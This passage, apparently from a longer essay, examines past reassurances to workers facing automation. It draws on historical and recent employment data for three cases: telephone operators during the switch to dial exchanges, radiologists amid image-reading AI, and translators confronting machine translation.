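Others put more weight on labour. Price thinks rising wages during and after the First World War were probably the main cause. Mass Moments, a Massachusetts history site, credits the Boston operators' strike of April 1919, which won them a raise and, in its account, convinced the company that it had to depend on them less. But the engineers had made their recommendation two years before the strike. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, seven months after the strike, and an exchange usually took two to three years to prepare, so the strike may have hurried the change but can't have started it.

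In their study of the workers, Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's population was by far the strongest predictor of whether it got the dial. Cities whose operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have it by 1940. AT&T also complained of a shortage of suitable women, but its own hiring practices were partly responsible. It wanted young, well-spoken high school graduates who lived with their families, and it hired no Black operators until after 1940.

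### What the engineers projected and what the staff read

In 1917 Bancroft Gherardi sent AT&T's chief engineer a memorandum on automatic switching. Company records from that decade include a projection that the equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%.

By April 1920 Gherardi was chief engineer, and he and Harry Charlesworth described the new system in the company magazine. They wrote pages about selectors and brushes but only a few lines about jobs, near the end, assuring staff that the growing system would still need its operators. They left out the 80% figure and quoted AT&T's president, who expected "proportionately small increases in the number of operators". A careful reader could have inferred more from their explanation that the equipment had to "replace enough operators to warrant its existence".

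Both the private figure and the public assurance could be right. Suppose that a dial exchange needs 80% fewer operators than a manual one with the same number of telephones, and apply that to the whole country, which is generous to the machine:

| Share of telephones on dial | Operators needed per telephone, compared with before | Growth in telephone use that keeps the total level |
|---|---|---|
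| 32% (as in 1930) | 74% | 1.3 times |
| 60% (as in 1940) | 52% | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 20% | 5 times |

Telephone use was growing fast enough to cover the first row easily. Gherardi and Charlesworth were correct about the system as a whole, which was their subject. But an operator worked in one exchange, which changed over in a few minutes, too quickly for its traffic to grow fivefold.

AT&T had good reason to be gentle, because it needed women to keep joining an occupation that it planned to shrink. The same issue of the magazine reported that operators had once been leaving at a rate of 80,000 a year, and its Cleveland pages mentioned rewards for employees who brought in recruits.

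High turnover could also have persuaded managers that nobody would get hurt. It was as high as 40% a year, according to internal memos. At that rate, only 22% of a group remains after three years, so a company that stopped hiring permanent staff three years before the change would come close to an 80% cut without dismissing anyone. But the rate was an average, and older women tended to stay while younger ones came and went, so those still at the switchboard on the last day would include many who had made a career of it.

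In this rare case, a private estimate survives alongside the public statement. The private estimate was much worse for operators, so the engineers were not fooling themselves about the machine. The bargaining view fits better, though the company was bargaining mostly for time and goodwill.

Later company publications were more cheerful. In a speech printed in AT&T's *Bell Telephone Quarterly* (1929), the company's president, Walter Gifford, listed the big-city dial telephone among the triumphs of research, saying that a few years earlier "even the most astute engineers thought [it] beyond the bounds of the attainable". Gherardi's department had recommended it eleven years before the speech. Gifford did not mention operators, but he said that modern communication allowed industry to produce more with less labour, and so raised everyone's standard of living. In 1932 Laura Smith, an AT&T employee,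 wrote in the same magazine that operators were rising to become chief operators and moving into the accounting, employment and engineering departments. Some did, but census records show that few of the women who lost their switchboard jobs found other work in the industry.

### The union's forecast

Julia O'Connor led the telephone operators' department that activists set up within the electrical workers' union in 1918. Its journal, the Union Telephone Operator, ran for two years and discussed "the automatic" in its first issue, in January 1921. According to *I'd Like to Place a Call* (2018), a post on the history blog Through the Hourglass that paraphrases the journal, the union assured members that telephone companies would need them for at least another generation because the new system would take so long to phase in.

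The union had an interest in making this forecast, since it wanted women to join and pay dues. The forecast was still good, and for the right reason, which is unusual among these reassurances. The change did take a long time, and AT&T replaced its last local operators 57 years after the forecast.

How long the forecast held for a member depended on where she worked. The company switched Lawrence, Massachusetts, to dial in December 1924, Worcester in June 1930, and Lowell, a manufacturing town similar to Lawrence and ten miles from it, in March 1939. An operator in Lowell who read the journal at 25 could have stayed at the switchboard until she was 43, while one in Lawrence had less than four years before the switch to dial.

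### How long the jobs lasted

Price gives these figures for the number of operators:

| Year | Operators |
|---|---|
| 1920 | about 178,000 |
| Around 1950 | about 342,000 |
| 1960 | under 250,000 |
| 1984 | 40,000 |
| 2019 | 1,460 |

These figures probably do not all count the same people. The 2019 figure covers only the telecommunications industry, so it leaves out operators on private switchboards in places such as hotels and hospitals. For 1920, Feigenbaum and Gross count 135,000 operators in the telephone industry and 6,000 elsewhere, well short of 178,000. But these differences are too small to account for the near doubling over thirty years or the collapse that followed.

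In 1964, when the number of telephone operators had already fallen by more than a quarter from its peak, the Barnard College economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the worst might be over. Callers now dialed most local calls themselves, but operators still handled credit card calls, conference calls, requests for numbers and long-distance calls from telephone booths. Baker suggested that "in the foreseeable future no machines will be devised" that could handle them all. In 1965 the Bell System opened its first permanent, fully electronic exchange in Succasunna, New Jersey. By 1984 the United States had about a sixth as many operators as in 1960.

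Later job counts refuted Baker's forecast. The exchange at Succasunna did not do so by itself, since it could not look up a number for a caller. Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for the error, because Baker had no switchboard job to lose and introduced the forecast with "it is possible". The mistake was to assume that machines would never handle the calls they could not yet handle. Those calls were hard for the electromechanical equipment of 1964, and Baker had no way to foresee what computers would be able to do with them.

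### What a cutover did to the women in a town

National totals can't isolate the dial's effect on operators, because demand for telephones was growing at the same time. Feigenbaum and Gross instead studied cutovers, when an exchange changed from operators to dial. Newspapers had to tell readers when to start dialling, so they searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates and added a list from AT&T's archives. They found 688 cities that switched before the census of April 1940. Most of their analysis covers about 2,850 cities with up to 100,000 people, because a company usually converted such a city all at once. Of these, 261 had switched.

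They compared each city before and after its cutover, then subtracted the change over the same years in similarly sized cities that had not switched. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as girls staying longer at school, cancels out. They checked that employment, marriage and schooling had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand.

The number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80%, immediately and permanently, so Gherardi's department had been about right. These jobs made up around 2% of the jobs these women held. Because turnover was so high, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the loss may have closed off a first job to as many as 10% to 15% of women in the most affected generations.

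Yet the next young women to grow up in those cities were as likely to have a job as before. About 40% of them worked, and a cutover to dial raised that share by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. The estimate is not very precise, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, so the data do not quite rule out that the jobs were never replaced, though they make it unlikely. The same result appears in larger cities and among women aged 26 to 35.

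Among young women who worked, the share employed as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points after a cutover to dial. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points, and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less, and women under 21 were more likely than the older women in this group to end up in restaurants. Measured by the typical pay of their occupations, these youngest workers were about 2% worse off.

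Cheaper telephone calls did not cause this recovery, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover, justifying the increase to regulators by the cost of the equipment. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that some employers, such as doctors who wanted a stenographer, had been losing out to the telephone company in hiring young women.

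### What happened to the operators themselves

The women who were already at the switchboards are much harder to follow from one census to the next, because most of them changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross got around this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. If a descendant has attached both a woman's 1920 record under her maiden name and her 1930 record under her married name, the two are already linked.

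This let them follow 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They gave extra weight to the kinds of women genealogists tend to miss. They then compared operators in cities that switched to dial during the decade with operators elsewhere, matching each operator with similar working women from her own neighbourhood.

| Age at the first census | Still operators ten years later, no cutover | Still operators ten years later, after a cutover | Effect of a cutover on having any job |
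|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 17% | 12% | 4 points lower |
| 21–25 | 25% | 17% | 3 points lower |
| 26 and over | 40% | 26% | 7 points lower |

(The first two columns of percentages measure the gap between operators and their matched neighbours, hardly any of whom were operators ten years later. The effects on having any job are uncertain for the two younger groups.)

Most operators would have left within ten years even without the dial. But among those over 25, a cutover removed about a third of the women who would otherwise have stayed, and about half of those it removed were no longer working. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of their counterparts in cities without a cutover, and they were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying one. Only about one in a hundred found a different job in the telephone industry because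 of the change, a small share to keep in mind when reading Laura Smith's 1932 article.

The US Women's Bureau had seen something similar at the time. Its 1933 report surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and 33 had found other work, such as shop, clerical or factory jobs, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay. That leaves 27, about a third, in neither group. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find openings, so they evidently did not expect turnover to solve the problem.

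### Comfort and alarm from the same event

The history of telephone operators can be used to reassure today's workers or to frighten them, depending on whether one looks at the whole country and the next generation or at the women who were operators when their city switched to dial. The United States had nearly twice as many operators in 1950 as in 1920, and the next generation of women found work as easily as anyone. But when a city switched to dial, its young operators lost at least half their jobs overnight, and its older operators were less likely to have any job ten years later than operators in cities that had not switched.

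The census figures for operators in the telephone industry show how both could happen at once:

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operators | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| White, American-born women aged 16–25 | 52,000 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| Everyone else, mostly older women | 21,000 | 42,000 | 74,000 | 110,000 |

During the 1930s, the number of young women working as operators fell by more than half, while the number of older women rose. The calls that still needed an operator, such as long-distance and emergency calls, were complicated, and the companies wanted experienced operators to handle them. Even so, a cutover to dial was more likely to hurt an older operator than an eighteen-year-old.

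In the company's message of 1920, Gherardi and Charlesworth reassured the women already at work and implied that there would be fewer openings for newcomers. The newcomers did lose those openings, but other employers hired them. The women the company had reassured were the ones who lost, on average, because they had put years into a skill that no other employer would pay as much for.

The reassurance for newcomers also depended on other local employers hiring young women. Cutovers did reduce young women's employment in the cities that the early Depression hit hardest, and the recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns, where most of the jobs went to men.

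## Radiologists and image-reading software: why the jobs remained

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists within five years. He allowed that "it might be 10 years", but added that "we've got plenty of radiologists already". The New Republic reprinted most of these words in October 2024, in an article by a trainee radiologist who had been in college when Hinton spoke.

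The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling at the time. Two other leading AI researchers shared the stage, and neither objected. Gans later separated Hinton's prediction, that software would take over diagnosis from images, from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, what the law allows and how many scans doctors order.

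The length of training also mattered. An American radiologist needs four years of medical school, a preliminary year, four years of residency (specialist training in a hospital) and one or two years of further training. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would have started work in 2026 or 2027, just as Hinton's longer time limit ran out.

Hinton has revised the forecast twice. In 2023 he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. In May 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images. Limiting the forecast to image analysis is consistent with his sentence about doing better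 than radiologists, but not with his advice to stop training them, because hospitals would still have to train people for the rest of the job.

### What the profession answered

The best-known reply is that AI won't replace radiologists, but "radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't". The New Republic credits it to Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and former president of the Radiological Society of North America. Like the printers' union in 1890, Langlotz promised the work to those who learned to use the machine. But his prediction could come true even if many radiologists lost their jobs. If software let each radiologist read twice as many scans, and the number of scans stayed the same, half of them could do all the reading.

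Langlotz's society and the American College of Radiology made a firmer claim in a letter to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical software companies may sell in the United States. They said that software as safe as the doctors it would replace was "a long way off" and that nobody should use autonomous programs yet, as AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports. The organisations were claiming jurisdiction and asking for a rule, as the bargaining view would predict, but they may also have been right about the software.

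Some people outside radiology, whose jobs were not at stake, reached similar conclusions. Gans and his co-authors discussed Hinton's statement in their book *Prediction Machines* and listed five roles that would stay human in the short and medium term, among them choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles.

### Jobs, pay and trainees

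The number of American radiologists rose, by an amount that depends on who is counting. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives the longest series, and Imaging Technology News (2024) counts those enrolled to treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older people:

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | +12% |
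| Radiologists enrolled with Medicare | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) | +17% |
| Residency posts | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) | +33% |
| Residents in training | 4,584 (2010) | 5,630 (2024) | +23% |

The number of radiologists has grown only slightly faster than the population, from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. Some employers have expanded their radiology staff much faster. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

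Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Gans quotes an earlier figure of $520,000, which was already 48% above the 2015 average. In May 2026 employers had 7,469 job postings open, about one for every five practising radiologists, and 1,470 of the postings had been open for more than 60 days.

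Official forecasters expect radiology jobs to keep growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% more of them between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to a CNN report that the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab reposted as *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* forecasts 47,119 radiologists in 2055, a quarter more than in 2023, even if the number of training posts stops growing. Demand for scans should rise by 17% to 27% over the same period, so the shortage would persist, according to *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* in Radiology Business. The forecasters worked from population growth, ageing and the rate at which radiologists leave, which can't be used to predict the effects of software. Many radiologists said on social media that they doubted the 30-year figures.

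O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, not the technologists who operate the scanners.

Hospitals ignored the advice to stop training radiologists. In 2026 they offered 1,478 training posts in diagnostic and interventional radiology, 5% more than the year before, although fewer people applied, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). Training takes five years after medical school, so if hospitals had taken the advice, the country would by now have lost five years' worth of new radiologists. With at least 1,100 places a year, that is about 5,500 people, or one in seven of those practising, in a profession that already can't fill its vacancies.

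### How well the software reads

Hinton was close to right about mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarises a review of 16 studies. The review uses AUC, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy breast. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect reader scores 1. In reader studies, where radiologists and software judge the same set of images, software alone scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81. But when researchers compared the software with radiologists' actual decisions in past screening, including every woman screened, the two did about equally well.

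Other images are much harder for software to read. *RadMatch* (2026) scored programs that write a full report from a scan, and compared them with a template that calls every patient normal. The template misses every disease but never reports a false one. Researchers ran 13 programs for CT, a three-dimensional X-ray, on four collections of scans. In 38 of the 41 runs, the programs did worse than the template because they reported more false findings than real ones.

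General chatbots have improved quickly at diagnosing hard cases. In September 2025 *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on 50 expert-level diagnoses. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same test, more than the trainees, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

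By mid-2026 the best models were nearly level with radiologists on plain accuracy. The second version of the test, with 200 cases, also asked readers how sure they were. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero, so a reader who was always certain but right only half the time would score zero overall. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Companies have since released stronger models, so the gap may be smaller now.

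Specialist systems can do better than chatbots at the tasks they are built for. According to Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the company's program scored 86% on a mock version of a British radiology exam, and every other model the company tested scored below 50%. Between 40% and 59% of human candidates pass the real exam at the first attempt. As of the report, no country had approved the program for use on patients.

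Good results in one hospital may not carry over to another. In *RadMatch*, the CT programs caught at most 38% of the significant findings in one collection of scans and at most 25% in the other three. The German company Vara, which sells software for reading mammograms, says that even the best model's accuracy can shift with new scanners, workflows or patient populations. Vara has little reason to exaggerate this problem as a seller of such software, but it also sells a monitoring system meant to catch it.

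### Software with a doctor

The strongest evidence concerns doctors and software together. In Sweden, the MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women at random to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and marked suspicious spots. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results:

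| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support caused more cancers to be missed at screening and appear before the next one. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in these cancers. They estimated a 12% decrease, with a margin of error extending to an 18% increase, so AI support met their standard, but the trial didn't show that it reduces these cancers. The reduction in workload was clearer, with radiologists having 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

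A larger German study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. However, they chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed.

There is less evidence on other scans. In a small test of *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a program that drafts CT reports, radiologists reported that interpreting a scan and writing it up took 13 minutes with the draft and 26 without. They said the program seldom found anything they had missed. Drafting a chest CT report was about 30% faster with another program, *Astra* (2026).

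The gain can disappear in everyday practice. *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) quotes Langlotz, who wrote the line about radiologists who use AI, as saying that "in some ways, detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down", since doctors have to check which flagged findings are real. According to the writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes, a tool typically looks for one condition in one type of image, and a radiologist would need dozens to cover a modest part of a day's work.

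### More scans, and work other than reading

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Americans got older and more of them had health insurance. Software probably added to the caseload too, by speeding up the scanner and so producing more scans to read. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNN that AI can produce a good MRI scan from fewer measurements, so a hospital can scan more patients in the same time.

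Doctors also order scans more freely. ACR Bulletin, the college's magazine, reported that at one large emergency department the use of CT scans of the blood vessels for headache or dizziness rose by 67% over five years, while the share that found anything fell. If insurers began refusing such scans, radiologists would lose work for reasons unrelated to AI.

By Mousa's account, reading images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes on supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and checking whether patients need the scans ordered for them. Caseloads grew by 25%, and this calculation assumes that the other tasks grew at the same rate. If software had halved the reading time for every scan, it would have saved a sixth of the work, and radiologists would still have had about 4% more to do than before (1.25 × 5/6 = 1.04). If it had taken over all the reading,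 they would have had about 17% less to do. So rising demand was enough to protect the jobs from software that halved reading time, but probably not from the complete takeover Hinton described.

Radiologists sometimes point to their contact with patients. "A computer can't hold a patient's hand when they're crying," Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Interventional radiologists use images to guide procedures such as opening a blocked artery. The share of radiologists who do no such procedures rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Hands-on care therefore can't explain why the typical radiologist kept a job.

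### Signatures, liability and payment

The US public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so a hospital that let software do it alone would lose the fee. According to Mousa, FDA rules also require a company to get new approval when it retrains an approved program, which slows improvements to tools already in use.

Nobody knows who would be legally liable for a cancer that software missed. Insurers are wary because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients, many more than one careless doctor would. These obstacles are greatest for software that reads images without a doctor's supervision.

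Payment rules discourage the use of AI even when a radiologist supervises it. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,041 AI devices for radiology, but hospitals could bill for only two kinds of newer AI under permanent payment codes, according to TriMed's *American College of Radiology (ACR)*. For most tools, then, the buyer pays for both the software and the radiologist but collects only one fee. Even so, AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* estimates that about half of American radiologists use AI in some way.

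Some employers say the rules are now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", if the hospitals took on the regulators. He wanted software to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. David Lubarsky, the head of a neighbouring hospital group, said its software is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 when it clears a woman who is not at high risk. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* also quotes Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, who called such executives "confidently uninformed" and predicted that patients would die.

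Lubarsky's figure of three errors in 10,000 sounds reassuring mostly because the disease is rare. Doctors in the German study found about six cancers per 1,000 women, so a program that called everyone healthy would be wrong at least 60 times in 10,000. Three is still far better than that. Katz and Suhail both have money or standing at stake, and the trials don't settle their dispute, because in MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram.

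For most of the decade, the rules probably mattered less than either side suggests. Until about 2025, hardly any software could read a whole scan and report on it, so the rules had little to block. Mammograms are the exception, because software could have taken over some of that reading several years ago.

### Right, but for which reasons?

Radiologists who expected to keep their jobs were right. They said software couldn't do the core of their work, which held true for most kinds of image but was already doubtful for mammograms. They also said a doctor must sign the report, and that remained true, partly because the profession argued for it.

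Langlotz's forecast that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't has proved less accurate. With about half the profession not using AI and thousands of posts unfilled, there is little sign that non-users are losing their jobs. Growth in the number of scans was the main protection for both groups, and none of the well-known replies to Hinton relied on it.

It is hard to show that radiologists were engaged in wishful thinking when they doubted Hinton's advice to stop training new ones, because Gans and his co-authors, who had no stake in radiology, doubted it too. Hinton had spent his career on neural networks and had his own reasons to expect much of them.

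For most of the past ten years, image-reading software could do only narrow parts of the reading, so the survival of radiologists shows that an occupation can absorb a set of limited tools. Bank tellers did the same for decades before customers began banking on their phones. Gans concludes more broadly that, because radiologists kept their jobs despite clear exposure to AI, we should be more confident that AI won't displace people elsewhere. That would follow if the software had been able to do all of the reading.

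Radiologists kept their jobs, but they read more studies every year for lower fees per study and burn out, says Jeff Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift and now runs an AI company. The time it takes to get an outpatient scan read also more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

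### Reading without a doctor

In September 2026 Vara won the first European certificate for software that closes a breast screening case on its own. If the software classifies a mammogram as clearly normal, no radiologist sees it, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and about 97% turn out normal. If the software cleared half of all mammograms and one radiologist read each of the rest, the number of readings per 100 women would fall from 200 to 50.

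The evidence behind the certificate is weaker than the MASAI trial's evidence for AI support. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, Vara relies mainly on PRAIM, which tested radiologists reading mammograms with the software's help rather than the software alone. Vara's monitoring system returns a site to full radiologist reading if its results drift outside set limits, and the company doesn't expect screening programmes to switch at once. The European Union won't legally require human oversight of such devices until August 2028.

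Allowing software to read medical images without a clinician may not change much by itself. In 2018, the FDA authorised software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease with no clinician interpreting them. In 2022, the EU cleared ChestLink, a program that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

American regulators are moving more slowly on radiology. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has cleared a tool that reads breast ultrasounds and drafts the report, and has given two companies' chest X-ray tools a status that speeds up review. A radiologist still checks the drafts from all three tools. The next step could resemble Utah's 2026 pilot of an AI that writes prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October that physicians' review of the AI's decisions loosens in stages during the pilot.

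One early sign that radiologists' reassurance was beginning to fail would be Medicare or a large private insurer paying for a reading that no doctor has done. Another would be a national screening programme letting software clear normal mammograms and then employing fewer radiologists. Programs would also have to beat *RadMatch*'s all-normal template on CT scans from hospitals that had no part in training them.

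Training posts and vacancies are the job figures to watch, because employers who expect to need fewer people can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone, as with the telephone operators. A fall in vacancies while the number of scans kept rising would suggest that software was the cause, whereas a fall in both might only mean that doctors had ordered fewer scans. Applications are a poor guide, because students may be reacting to the forecasts. Reincke worries that talk of AI will put students off and make the shortage worse.

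## Translators and machine translation: what happened to the work and the pay

Medicare pays an American hospital for a scan only if a doctor reads it. Most buyers of translations face no such rule. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, translators and interpreters generally need no certification, although most states require it of court interpreters. Customers can therefore use a machine whenever its output is good enough for them. Translators have also been told for much longer than radiologists that a person will stay in the process, and the people telling them have had quite different motives.

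### The box in the pen

On 8 January 1954 the New York Times and other newspapers reported on their front pages that a computer had translated Russian into English in a demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, but according to Hutchins, a historian of the field, the demonstration led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon.

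Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, thought machines could not translate well without human help. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) rests this case on one sentence, "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy called John who has been looking for his toy box and is happy to find it. Readers see at once that the pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel argued that the neighbouring words alone don't show this, and that readers also rely on knowing that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.

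Colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which could never be big enough because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could pick the right meaning. Even if such sentences were rare, any service that promised the quality of a human translator would have to employ a post-editor.

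Bar-Hillel also warned against being impressed by partial success. Multiplying together the possible meanings of each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence might give tens of thousands of possible English versions. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three meanings for each of the other four cuts this to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The four remaining words are the ones that need understanding, so eliminating more than 99% of the versions does not mean that 99% of the job is done. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the job to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent never to be achieved.

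None of this was meant to comfort translators. Bar-Hillel complained that the dream of full automation was delaying machines that could already save translators' time. Another researcher, Oettinger (1963), agreed with the main points and blamed the dream partly on "the wishful thinking of potential users". In these years, the people most open to the charge of wishful thinking were those who wanted machine translation to succeed.

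In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to look into machine translation. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), considered whether the country had too few translators and whether it had too much translation. According to Pangeanic, a translation company, the committee found that no computer had yet translated general scientific writing without human help, and that none was likely to do so soon. The committee saw post-editing as the alternative to fully automatic translation but could not work out what it would cost. American research funding shrank, though some projects continued.

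Translators at first regarded machine translation with "amusement and mockery", according to a 2018 position paper by the American Translators Association (ATA). They were right to doubt it for several decades, and Bar-Hillel's forecast for the "foreseeable future" was a good one. But his reason no longer holds, since any current chatbot can work out which kind of pen held John's box. Neural networks learned enough about boxes and pens from enormous quantities of text, much of it about other things, without anyone writing the encyclopedia he thought a machine would need.

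### From assistant to first draft

Martin Kay, a computational linguist, turned the idea that people and machines should share the work into a design. In Kay's *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation*, a 1980 proposal reprinted in a journal in 1997, the computer is a "translator's amanuensis", a word processor with a few extra aids. Kay thought full automation stood "no chance" of meeting the growing need for translation. But the proposal also included a less comfortable prospect for translators, that gradual improvements to the assistant could eventually lead to full automation.

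The aid that caught on was the translation memory, a database that stores sentences a translator has already translated and suggests them when a similar one comes up. In *Are Translators Necessary?* (Latin American Literature Today, 2025), a translator recalls the makers of such tools promising, about 25 years ago, that they would merely assist: "There was nothing to worry about, we were told." That was probably an honest description of the software, but it could not cover what agencies, which stand between most freelance translators and their clients, would later do about rates.

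Google Translate appeared in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. That year Nicholas Hartmann, the ATA's president, addressed a conference of machine translation researchers on behalf of its 11,000 members. *Real voices* (Hartmann, 2010) argues for human translators on the grounds that they convey "authentic voices based on much more than words".

In August 2016 the International Federation of Translators (FIT), which represents associations around the world, argued that machines were "unlikely to completely replace human translators in the foreseeable future" because they lacked creativity and common sense. It expected "plenty of work" in demanding texts, such as specialised legal and medical documents and marketing. Cornelius (2016) qualified this in a paper presented on FIT's behalf, saying there would be enough work for translators "who do not feel threatened by MT".

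Within weeks Google began switching to neural networks, which used the context of whole sentences and produced much more fluent translations. In April 2017 FIT was still confident that professionals "will not simply act as post-editors". But it also warned members of strong downward pressure on rates and advised them to charge by the hour or the project instead of by the word, so it was not only telling them what they wanted to hear.

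### Which reasons survived

| | Reason for keeping a person |
|---|---|
| 2010, ATA's president | Translation conveys voices, and that takes more than words |
| 2016, FIT | Machines lack creativity and common sense |
| 2018, ATA | Computers do not understand what they translate |
| 2021, FIT | Post-editing needs skills that even translators must learn |
| 2023, ATA | Creative and high-stakes work needs an expert |
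| 2024, FIT | Unsupervised machine interpreting is too risky |

In 2018 the American Translators Association's (ATA) whole argument was that computers "understand neither the source nor the target text", so reliable translation required "human and machine!" The slogan resembles the radiologists' one about colleagues who use AI. The ATA's statement on AI of December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, no longer gave that reason. The association accepted that software was helpful for "low-stakes, time-sensitive tasks" but defended the need for human translators in cases like a patient facing a medical decision. It promised training and pressure for safeguards, but did not predict that there would be enough work.

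The argument that machines do not understand what they translate may still be true, but it stopped mattering to many buyers once the text was usable, much as the Linotype's inability to think had not mattered to publishers. The argument about stakes has lasted because a more fluent machine does not settle who is responsible for a mistake. The argument about creativity has lasted too, especially among book translators. CEATL, the European council of literary translators' associations, titled its 2023 statement "Machines are Not Translators". Stroman (2023), in *Statements by ATA and The European Council of Literary Translators' Associations*, passed it on to a mailing list and remarked that it was understandably stronger than the ATA's.

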